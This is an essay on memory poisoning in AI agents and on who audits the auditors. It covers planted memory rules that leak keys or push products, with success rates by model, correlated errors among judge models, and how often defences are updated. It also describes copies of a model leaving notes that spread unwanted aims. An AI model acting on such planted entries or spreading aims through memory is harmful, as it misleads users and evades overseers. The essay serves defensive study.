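# Who Audits the Auditor? The Regress in AI Oversight, Memory Auditors, and Defences That Keep Being Updated

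## Agent memory, the auditors that inspect it, and the question of who checks them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as files, a web browser or an email account. In most current systems, the model's weights do not change as it works, and each session starts with no record of earlier ones. Developers therefore give the agent a persistent memory, which is text or records that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. A memory auditor inspects those entries for errors and sabotage. The auditor is usually a rule set, a program or a second model, and sometimes a person. It can also be wrong, so something has to check it too.

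### What an agent keeps between sessions

Claude Code, a coding agent, has two kinds of memory, according to Anthropic's documentation: CLAUDE.md files, in which users write standing instructions, and auto memory, which holds notes the model writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both into the model's context at the start of every conversation. Other agents keep a database of short records and fetch only those that resemble the current request. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a typical system of this kind, which fetches the ten closest matches for each question. Agents also store summaries of long sessions, which they write when a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once.

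Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort the contents of agent memory into facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can follow again. They also distinguish four ways an agent comes to write an entry: on an explicit instruction, under a standing policy in its setup ("save relevant information"), when condensing a long session, or when it decides to turn a finished task into a reusable skill. The model judges what to store in every case except the first, where the wording of the instruction determines it.

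Suppose an employee at a small firm asks its purchasing assistant to compare prices for cardboard boxes. One of the web pages the assistant reads falsely lists Harrow Packaging as the firm's approved supplier. Whoever runs the page put the claim there for agents to find. The assistant has a standing policy to save useful facts, so it stores the note "Approved supplier for packaging: Harrow." Three weeks later, another employee asks for more boxes, and the assistant retrieves the note and places the order with Harrow.

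In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful entry into an agent's persistent memory so that it steers later behaviour. Ordinary prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in text the model reads, works only while that text is in the model's context. Dash and colleagues point out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security foundation OWASP, identifies the core problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a chain from a web page to a stored summary to an action weeks later, and observe that a check on any single exchange cannot cover both ends of it.

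The assistant still treats the note as trustworthy three weeks later partly because the model receives everything as one stream of text, with no structural boundary between the firm's instructions and a stranger's web page. The note's origin has also been lost, and Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. Bhowmik also points out that the search that retrieves the note ranks entries by similarity to the request and never by trust, so a well-worded false entry about packaging suppliers can rank as high as a true one.

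### Two reasons to inspect it

Outside attackers are the better documented reason to audit agent memory. Dash and colleagues tested attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and got their intended content into memory in 50.46% of attempts on average.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens after a hostile entry is in an agent's memory. The team planted false rules in the memory files of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran two models on each, with ten trials per case. A rule that would expose the user's private login key worked in 80% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30% on GPT-5.2, but never on the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The stronger models usually did follow a rule that looked like routine setup but installed an outdated software package with known security holes. Opus 4.7 complied in 90% of trials and GPT-5.5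 in 80%. The planted rule most similar to the supplier note called for recommending a particular credit card in all financial advice. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in every trial and Opus 4.7 in none. Refusing to follow a rule did not remove it from memory. When the team repeated the same attack over a series of sessions, the planted text survived to the end in 96.7% of Opus 4.7's runs, the highest share of the four models. On the credit-card rule, Opus typically flagged the problem and asked the user whether to delete the lines, which left them there for a later session on a weaker model. Ten trials in one invented workspace give only rough percentages, but a gap between 0% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance.

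It is less clear how easily such a rule gets into the files. Gadgil and colleagues could not reliably make the agents write outside content into their own memory files, but they tried this only in an initial exploration. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested this directly and reports average success rates of 66.9% on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw, so it should count for more on whether the attack can be done. The evidence on how much harm follows is mixed. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave Claude Code (running the newer Sonnet 5.5) and OpenCode, another coding agent, malicious memory files meant to make them write vulnerable code. Over 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. A poisoned memory can therefore be dangerous or have almost no effect,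 depending on the attacker's aim and the model.

The other reason for auditing is that memory can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose Harrow once delivered on time and an employee remarked that it seemed fine. A summary of that month might read "Harrow is reliable", and a later summary of summaries might read "preferred supplier: Harrow". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and attributes it mainly to repeated, lossy summarising. It also describes goal drift, in which biases that build up in memory pull an agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. They also warn that a cluster of slightly biased entries may shift behaviour long before any one of them would trip a safety filter. An auditor that examines entries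 one at a time could miss such a cluster.

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that developers will build agents that can learn on the job because they are worth more than agents that cannot. (Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend.) Most of what such an agent learns only helps it do its task, but some new beliefs change what its goals mean in practice. An agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude, and record, that "people" includes some animals or some AIs. Its values would keep their wording but apply to different things. Herd doubts that anyone can cleanly separate this sort of learning from the useful sort. In April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. Agents that write their own notes are now ordinary products, which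 supports his prediction that developers would build them. He acknowledged that his evidence that values shift as a result was anecdotal.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a selection effect that could make things worse. If only a few running copies of a model have an unwanted long-term aim, they have a motive to leave notes that pass it on, so the shared memory fills with their notes rather than those of the indifferent majority. Tests before release could easily miss this, because the problem appears only after a long history of reading and writing that testers cannot reproduce within their budget. The author calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear concrete example. Attackers are therefore the stronger reason to audit memory today, but an auditor built to spot them would be least prepared for drift in aims.

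### Where an auditor can stand, and what it can be

A write-time auditor examines a candidate entry before the agent stores it, when the evidence about its origin is best. In the supplier case, it could notice that a claim about the firm's own approvals came from a stranger's website. *MemPoison* (2026) explains that such a check has access to the candidate entry, its source channel and the current memory, but not to the later requests that will retrieve the entry. Without those requests, the sentence about Harrow looks harmless.

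A read-time auditor filters search results before the agent uses them, though some designs wait until just before the agent acts. The stakes are clearer by then, but there is less evidence to judge by. In Bhowmik's version, the auditor receives one short stored string, without the conversation it came from or the question it is meant to answer. The auditor also judges the same entry again each time it is retrieved, so it can repeatedly admit a bad entry or reject a good one.

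The last place to stand is after harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a bad output that somebody has already noticed and ask which entries caused it. They remove one retrieved entry, run the agent again on the same request, and score the entry by the difference:

influence of entry *m* = harm of the original output − harm of the output without *m*

Tan and colleagues combine the influence score with a second score, which is high for entries that contradict their neighbours in the memory, and delete the entries that rank highest on the two together. This should work well for the supplier note, provided that someone notices the odd order. If two notes both named Harrow, removing either one would change little. Tan and colleagues accept that the influence score is weaker when several entries support the same behaviour, which is why they add the second score.

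At any of these points the auditor may be a set of fixed rules, a model or a person. One rule set in Bhowmik's tests searches for eight text patterns typical of injected commands, such as "ignore previous instructions". It needs little compute and is predictable, but it would let the supplier note through because the note contains no command. Another rule blocks everything that did not come from the user, which would stop the note but also every true fact the assistant might have learned from the web.

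A model can assess what an entry means. In the simplest arrangement, which *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses as a baseline, a small commercial model receives the retrieved entries and returns a cleaned set. A-MemGuard, a more elaborate design, has the model reason separately from each retrieved entry and treats as suspect any entry whose reasoning differs from the consensus. It then turns the suspect reasoning into a "lesson" and stores it in a separate memory for later decisions. The version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, quarantines an entry if its divergence score exceeds 0.5. That version skips the check when there is only one entry, because there is no consensus to compare it with. If the Harrow note were the assistant's only record about packaging suppliers, that version would not check it.

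People can also check an agent's memory. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, a system in which humans approve candidate memories before the agent may rely on them. Gadgil and colleagues want explicit review of changes to the most influential files. But reviewers have to know there is something to review. Santos de Moura and Güler found that Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode mentioned the file almost exclusively in its reasoning trace and rarely in the final message that the developer reads.

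### Who checks the auditor

A model auditor has to read the supplier note to judge it, so the attacker's text reaches the auditor just as it reached the assistant. If both run on the same model, as they did in Bhowmik's experiment to keep the comparison clean, wording that gets past one may well get past the other. The auditor also has settings that somebody chose, such as the 0.5 threshold, and it may have a memory. If three false notes about Harrow outnumber one true note about the real supplier, a consensus check would single out the true note as the anomaly and could store a lesson against it. The auditor's verdicts, settings and lessons therefore need inspecting too, and whatever inspects them will have its own inputs, weaknesses and settings. Alan Shark, in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, calls this the infinite regress problem and lists shared blind spots alongside it. Every checker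 needs a checker, so no finite chain of checkers is fully checked. In practice, chains end at a trusted root, a component that people rely on without a further check. It may be a piece of code, a person or a company.

One obvious response is to deny the auditor access to the memory, and Redwood Research proposes a form of this. A model that reads a memory full of some unwanted aim might come to endorse the aim and not report it. A second copy of the model that cannot read the memory cannot be influenced that way, but, as Redwood Research acknowledges, it also lacks the context it would need. For example, if it sees only an order to Harrow Packaging, it cannot tell whether Harrow is an approved supplier.

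An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds, so an auditor that catches today's false supplier note may miss next month's. The firm could use a rolling defence, renting an auditor from a vendor that repeatedly replaces the rules or the model on its own schedule, or a frozen defence, downloading a model to its own hardware and never replacing it. A rolling defence can be updated to counter new attacks, so many people expect it to be safer. But each update is a change that the firm did not make and probably cannot inspect, so the firm has to trust the vendor. Does an auditor that its vendor keeps updating leave the firm safer than a frozen one? If so, has the updating shortened the chain of unchecked checkers or only put the vendor at the end of it?

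## The regress as an argument: when another checker helps and when it does not

The demand that every checker have a checker sounds like common sense, but taken strictly it would rule out relying on any auditor at all. The argument has four premises:

1. Every checker can be wrong, deceived or compromised.
2. It is safe to rely on something that can fail in these ways only if another checker has checked it.
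3. Checking cannot run in a circle, so a checker gains nothing from the approval of another checker that depends on it.
4. Any real system has a finite number of checkers.

Conclusion: every real system relies on at least one checker that is not safe to rely on.

The conclusion follows, because a finite chain without circles has a last checker. Nothing has checked that checker and it can fail, so by premise 2 it is unsafe. Anyone who wants to keep using auditors has to reject a premise.

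### Which premise to give up

The theory of knowledge has an older version of this problem. A belief needs a reason, that reason is another belief that needs its own reason, and so on. Aristotle discusses it in the *Posterior Analytics*. Sextus Empiricus records the sceptics' version, in which anyone who keeps giving reasons must go on forever, go round in a circle or stop at something unproved. Foundationalists accept a stopping point and argue that some beliefs need no further support. Coherentists accept something like the circle, a web of beliefs that support one another. A few philosophers, including Peter Klein, accept the endless series.

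Appealing to a trusted root is the foundationalist's answer applied to auditors. Its defenders deny premise 1 for one component, on the ground that it is too simple to fail in the relevant way. This is most plausible for short programs whose behaviour can be proved. Premise 1 is obviously true of a person or a company, so anyone who makes one of these the root has to deny premise 2 instead and claim that the firm may rely on the root anyway. Alan Shark's article in Route Fifty faces this difficulty. He makes human judgement the final arbiter over AI auditors, but also writes that people cannot keep up with the scale and complexity of AI systems, and that some admit to relying on them too much.

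Having auditors check each other is the coherentist response, which denies premise 3. Suppose the firm with the purchasing assistant runs two auditors over the assistant's memory, and each also reviews the other's verdicts, so that each might catch the other's faults. The usual objection to coherentism still applies, because a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. Two auditors can agree that Harrow Packaging is an approved supplier because the same false note misled them both. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would have disagreed if one of them had been wrong.

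Another reply challenges premise 2 directly. The firm can accept some errors if they are rare enough for what is at stake, and each level of checking may be easier than the one below it. The purchasing assistant has to read arbitrary web pages and act on them. Its auditor only has to decide whether a short note is fit to store. Whoever checks the auditor only has to plant 100 false notes and count how many get through. If 10 do, the true miss rate for notes of that kind is probably between 6% and 17%, which may be tolerable for notes about cardboard boxes but not for notes about bank details. The parallel with the theory of knowledge weakens here because the sceptic asks whether a belief has any justification at all, while the firm asks how often its auditor fails, which it can measure.

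Showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. The tests must also resemble what the system will meet in use. After any fix, the cautious course they describe is to treat the program as new and restart the count, which would be hard to do for an auditor that changes every week. Adaptive attackers add a problem that the philosophers' regress does not have, because the attackers' next false notes may look nothing like the 100 in the test.

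Nobody who builds software denies premise 4 outright. A vendor comes closest by promising never to stop revising its auditor, which spreads the chain of checks out over time.

A business would find it hard to rely on any reply to the regress except the one that tolerates some error. That reply works only if adding another checker lowers the error.

### What a second and a third auditor add

Suppose an auditor misses 10% of the bad entries that reach it. Out of 1,000 bad entries, 100 get through. If a second auditor also misses 10%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first one's, it lets through 10 of those 100. A third leaves 1, or 0.1% of the original 1,000:

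0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

On these assumptions, the regress hardly matters. Nobody has checked the third auditor, but each new auditor divides the remaining error by ten, so the firm can stop adding auditors when the error is small enough.

Now suppose that 30% of each auditor's misses have a common cause, such as a phrasing that fools the model all three run on. That makes 30 of the 1,000 entries, and they get past every auditor. Of the other 970, each auditor misses 70 for reasons of its own, a rate of about 7.2%. Two auditors both miss about 5 of these, and three all miss fewer than 1. In total, two auditors let through 3.5% of bad entries and three let through 3.0%. In general, if γ is the share of bad entries that fool everyone and q is the rate at which each auditor misses the rest, the share that gets past k auditors is

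γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but γ does not change.

When one flaw or attack defeats several checkers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The share of a component's failures that have a common cause is its beta factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites data on redundant hardware with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4, so 30% is not an extreme guess. The paper also describes a system of three channels that works as long as at least two of them do. For the system's chance of failure to stay below 1 in 1,000, each channel could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

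Adding auditors also blocks more good entries. If each auditor independently flags 2% of good entries by mistake, and one flag blocks an entry, three auditors block 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of good entries.

| Auditors | Bad entries missed, independent auditors | Bad entries missed, 30% common cause | Good entries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
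| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

The trade-off gets worse if bad entries are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 new entries are bad. In the common-cause case, adding the third auditor blocks about 190 more good entries per 10,000 and stops, on average, 0.05 more bad ones. The firm would therefore block about 4,000 good entries for each extra bad one it stopped. It could instead block an entry only when at least two of the three auditors flag it, which would reduce the share of good entries blocked to about 0.1%. But three independent auditors would then miss 2.8% of bad entries, and three with the common cause would miss 4.4%.

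### Why separately built auditors fail on the same entries

The firm might try to remove the common cause by buying auditors from different vendors. Software engineers have tried the equivalent, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 such versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

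Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation the year before, which Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended. It requires no contact between the teams and no shared code, only that some inputs are harder than others. Applied to auditors, let θ be the difficulty of a bad entry: of all the auditors that developers could build by a given method, the share that would miss it. If two auditors come from that method, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen bad entry is

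average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two checkers' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a bad entry would be the square of the average miss rate. The actual chance is that square plus the variance in the miss rate across bad entries. The variance is never negative, so the pair does worse than independent checkers would unless every bad entry is equally hard to catch.

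For example, suppose an auditor misses 5% of easy bad entries and 55% of hard ones, and that 10% of bad entries are hard. It still misses 10% of bad entries overall, but two such auditors would both miss 3.25% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The supplier note is probably one of the hard entries because it contains no command.

With two auditors, the miss rate is close to the 3.5% in the common-cause example, but here it falls to 1.7% with three and 0.5% with five, because no entry fools every auditor. A firm that has tested its auditors only in pairs therefore cannot tell how much a third would help. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, make this point about AI auditors and credit it to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

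Littlewood and Miller's extension lets the two versions come from different methods, A and B. A covariance then takes the place of the variance:

chance that both miss = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

If the entries that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent auditors. Suppose half of all bad entries are disguised instructions and half are false facts. Auditor A misses 2% of the instructions and 18% of the false facts, and auditor B does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but only 0.36% of bad entries get past both. Pairing a check on where an entry came from with a model that assesses its meaning might come closer to this than pairing two models. Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but under his model two different methods are still better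 than two samples of the same one, other things being equal.

The evidence from working systems that use such diversity is encouraging but limited. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in safety-critical systems that used it, including several Airbus aircraft. But they judged the public data insufficient to show that diversity had achieved more than the same effort spent on other precautions would have. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements.

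Even identical copies can help if they are in slightly different states when a problem occurs. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, which let them tolerate 82% of the failures that software caused. Paul Ammann and Knight experimented with giving a program a slightly altered version of an input on which it had failed. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. The firm could similarly show its auditor a reworded copy of each note, but this would probably not help with the Harrow note, because rewording it would not make it true.

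### How many opinions a panel of models is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated answers contain. If n auditors have an average correlation of r between their errors, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent auditors whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. It equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. Adding auditors can never raise it above 1/r. In the 30% common-cause example, r is about 0.28, so three auditors are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.6.

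Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority label from the 100 people who labelled that pair. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all 36 pairs of models, was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

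A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which is a serious problem for auditors that vouch for each other. Using models from different developers helped little, because errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

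However, many of the items are ambiguous. If people split 55 to 45 and every model picks the minority answer, Kohli's method counts nine shared errors where there may be none. Ambiguity probably inflates the correlation, but it cannot explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it was worth 1.99.

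A much larger panel does no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same family of datasets and found that 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The figure depends on the measure used. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 people when judged by how closely the spread of their answers matched the spread of human answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 when judged by the variety of their errors. A panel can therefore make many different mistakes and still have an average that is far off.

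Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.41 independent votes. In 1996 Littlewood raised the possibility that common causes account for a larger share of failures as components become more reliable, but found little hard evidence either way. The 2026 results are consistent with that possibility, though the experiment does not identify why the models' errors were correlated.

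Adding five small open models to six frontier models gave the panel more independent evidence, raising its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The small models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the frontier models. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of 300 pairs, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that effective votes do not predict how often a majority will be right.

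They also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. An attacker who finds wording that fools three auditors out of five could produce this pattern. Neither Kohli nor Li and colleagues tested models under attack, so a memory auditor facing an attacker may have less independent support than their figures suggest.

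### Grading an audit by its independence

Since independence comes in degrees, calling an auditor "independent" tells a buyer little. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, and an auditor that a regulator or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3.
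- Substrate independence concerns the technical components that the auditor shares with the agent. The same model, prompts and tools score 0. A different model, vendor and set of tools scores 2, and a score of 3 requires that they share no learned component at all.
- Evidence independence concerns who could have altered the records. The agent's own account scores 0 and the provider's ordinary logs score 1. Records that reveal later tampering score 2, and records that also reveal fabrication at the source score 3.

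The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because an attacker needs only one weak point. A regulator that uses the agent's own model to check the agent's reports would score 3, 0 and 0, so its grade would be 0.

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools, permissions and memory, maps who pays and instructs whom, and traces the components that the two sides share. It then grades each record used to support the opinion and runs test attacks on the agent. A named human decides on the opinion, and the report includes it with all three scores. If a vendor withholds details of what it runs, the substrate score cannot exceed 1. If the auditor is an AI agent, the same steps apply to it. An auditor that runs on the same model and setup as the purchasing assistant, and sees only notes the assistant wrote, would score 0 on both substrate and evidence, regardless of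 who sold it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to an agent that matches invoices to orders. One of their four test faults resembles the Harrow case, in that a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning. They assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of the auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's if both use the same model. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. An internal audit that uses a second agent on the same model and ordinary logs catches and reports 5.9% of the faults the agent missed for two of the four kinds, and none for the other two, which require tamper-evident records. An outside firm that uses the same model but has such records reaches 8.9% on the kind of fault it catches least often. An internal team with different models, a fixed rule-based check and secured records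 reaches 51.6%. On these assumptions, changing the models, checks and records used in an audit helps far more than moving the audit to an outside firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that these percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. Plausible changes to the assumptions move the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. The 51.6% falls to 30.6% if the rule-based check helps only with the faults it directly tests for. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so more auditing always looks better. For auditors from different vendors, the paper uses a common-cause share of 46%, taken from Kohli's panel. It describes this figure as only indicative, because the panel judged sentences and did not audit agents. An engineering standard cited in the paper puts the share at 0.5% to 5% for diverse electronics.

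The protocol has trusted roots of its own. Its highest evidence score depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the secure hardware, and its substrate score depends on vendors telling the truth about what they run.

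## The argument for a defence the vendor keeps updating, and the objections to it

Suppose the firm with the purchasing assistant downloads a publicly available model to audit the assistant's memory and never replaces it. An attacker who learns or guesses which model the firm uses can download a copy and test thousands of wordings of the Harrow Packaging note on it without the firm seeing any of the attempts. A wording that reliably gets past the copy should also get past the firm's auditor if the settings are similar, and it will keep working for as long as the firm keeps the model.

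If the firm rents its auditor from a vendor instead, the attacker has no copy to study. Each trial note has to go through an account on the vendor's servers, which costs money and leaves a record. A wording that worked on Thursday may fail after the vendor updates the auditor on Friday. The vendor also handles attacks on all its customers, so if a bakery catches a false supplier note, the vendor can fix the auditor before anyone tries the same trick on the firm.

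Two papers proposing adaptive defences, *Self-Evolving Defense* and *EvoDefense*, support part of this argument. According to *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), attackers keep learning about a fixed defence as they encounter it, while the defence learns nothing from the attacks it has blocked or let through. In its tests, one adaptive attack succeeded in 97.9% of attempts on an agent behind Llama Guard 3, a downloadable filter from Meta, compared with 98% when the agent had no defence. *EvoDefense* (2026) also claims that fixed defences soon fall behind. Both papers' proposals look better if fixed defences look weak. Neither design needs a vendor to host it. *EvoDefense* revises the instructions it gives the model as attacks come in, without changing the model's weights.

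### Gwern's upgraded assistants

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) applies similar reasoning to personal assistants. He wants each person to have a model trained to emulate their values and preferences, which would screen incoming messages for scams, among other jobs. He complains that an attacker who finds a successful attack on a current chatbot can replay it. He expects the assistants to keep up with attackers because their underlying models would be upgraded periodically and because he believes defenders have an advantage.

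Gwern gives no argument that defenders have the advantage, and the claim is doubtful. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, judges that AI currently favours attackers in finding and exploiting software flaws, and may do so for some time. Gwern has also founded a company to build these assistants, and the essay reports no tests of them against attackers.

Gwern estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that lag persists, a firm that installs the best open model today and freezes it for a year will end the year 18 to 24 months behind. A firm that replaces its local model whenever a better open one appears will stay 6 to 12 months behind. Gwern cites the lag to warn that attackers everywhere will soon have the abilities of today's closed models. But attackers who rely on open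 models are subject to the same lag, so a local auditor that the firm keeps current would be roughly level with them, while a frozen one would fall behind even these attackers. The lag doesn't measure how many false supplier notes an auditor would miss, because a model can improve at mathematics or coding without getting better at spotting them.

### Who hosts the auditor, and how often it changes

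The argument compares a frozen auditor on the firm's hardware with a changing one on the vendor's servers, so it varies two things at once. Who hosts the auditor affects how easily attackers can copy it and who can read the firm's data. How often it changes affects how long a working attack lasts. All four combinations are possible:

| | Changes often | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor hosts it** | A filtering service that the vendor retrains on new attacks | A dated version of a hosted model, such as GPT-4-0613 |
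| **Firm hosts it** | Antivirus software that fetches new virus signatures every day | A model downloaded once, such as Qwen 3.6 27B |

According to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), it is common practice in industry for an operator to use a single filter and continually update it. Such a filter could go in either row. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* illustrates the frozen local case. It shows users how to download the Qwen model and enter its exact name in the agent's settings, and the model then stays the same until the user downloads another. Antivirus software is the most familiar example of a local defence that isn't frozen. Attackers can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like, but the vendor keeps changing what it detects.

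People who warn against local models are often concerned with how capable the model is, rather than how often it changes. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to pick the latest and best model for any agent with tools, because smaller and cheaper ones follow hostile instructions more readily. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, calls cheap and local models "very gullible", according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*. Quesma's *The security paradox of local LLMs* makes the same criticism and describes an attack that ran the attacker's code on a developer's machine in 43.5% of attempts. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an agent that withstood 6,000 attempts to hijack it. Willison credits the large labs' efforts to train their frontier models against such attacks, but adds that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated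 attacker would fail. None of this shows that frequent change helps, since a firm that replaced one weak model with another every week would still have a weak auditor.

### How long a working attack lasts

A simple model can separate the effect of updating from everything else. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an attacker starts looking for a way past the auditor as soon as each update comes out and needs T days on average to find one, with the same chance of success on every day of the search. The attack then works until the next update, U days after the last one, which cancels it and sends the attacker back to the start. At t days after an update, the chance that the attacker already has a working attack is 1 − e^(−t/T). Averaging this over the whole period gives the share of time for which the auditor is exposed:

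exposure = 1 − (T/U)(1 − e^(−U/T))

If T is 10 days, an auditor updated weekly is exposed 28% of the time, one updated monthly 68%, and one left unchanged for a year 97%.

The assumption that every update stops every attack favours the vendor. If half of working attacks survive an update, the attacker starts about a third of weeks with an attack that still works, and exposure with weekly updates rises to 52%.

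| Time between updates | Exposure if updates cancel every attack | Exposure if half of attacks survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 13% |
| 1 week | 28% | 52% |
| 30 days | 68% | 84% |
| Frozen for a year | 97% | 97% |

The share that survives probably depends on whether the vendor has noticed the attack. A vendor that has seen the Harrow note can train the auditor to catch it. Otherwise, the note will fail only if an unrelated change happens to break it. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), attacks developed against one model mostly worked on others too, including a stronger one, while the defences carried over less well. Those attacks tried to extract private information rather than poison memory, but the results suggest that replacing the model does not by itself stop an attack.

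Memory poisoning also makes attacks slower to notice. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists delayed feedback about whether attacks have succeeded among the obstacles to adaptive defences. In the supplier example, three weeks pass before the assistant acts on the note. A vendor that updates weekly would have released about three new versions before there was an odd order to investigate.

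Results also depend heavily on T, the attacker's search time. If attackers need only one day, perhaps because they have automated the search, weekly updates leave the auditor exposed 86% of the time, and the vendor would have to update every 17 hours to get back to 28%. If they need 100 days, weekly updates cut exposure to 3%, while an auditor left unchanged for a year is exposed for 73% of that year. Keeping the auditor on the vendor's servers matters mainly because it may make T longer, since the attacker cannot search on a private copy.

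Exposure also makes an auditor that inspects entries only when the agent writes them look safer than it is. An attacker needs one successful write, and the entry stays in memory after the update that would have caught it. With T at 10 days and weekly updates that cancel everything, the attacker still finds a working attack in about half of all weeks, or about 26 times a year. The update does nothing about entries already in memory unless the new auditor rereads them. Rereading may then find entries that the previous auditor missed, which a frozen auditor is unlikely to do however often it rereads them. An auditor that inspects entries when the agent retrieves them does this rereading automatically.

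### The vendor's update channel

A firm that lets a vendor update its auditor every week has to trust the vendor's staff, the machines that build each update and the channel that delivers it. An attacker who controls any of these could send an update that tells the auditor to approve Harrow, and wouldn't need to find a clever wording for the supplier note.

Attackers have already used a coding agent's supply chain in this way. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection and installed a rogue copy of OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. According to the security firm grith.ai, Cline had set up an automated Claude session to sort incoming reports of problems with its software. An AI system that helped maintain the product thus gave attackers a way into its users' machines.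 A vendor that uses AI agents to build its memory auditor could have the same weakness, so the auditor's supply chain would also need to be audited.

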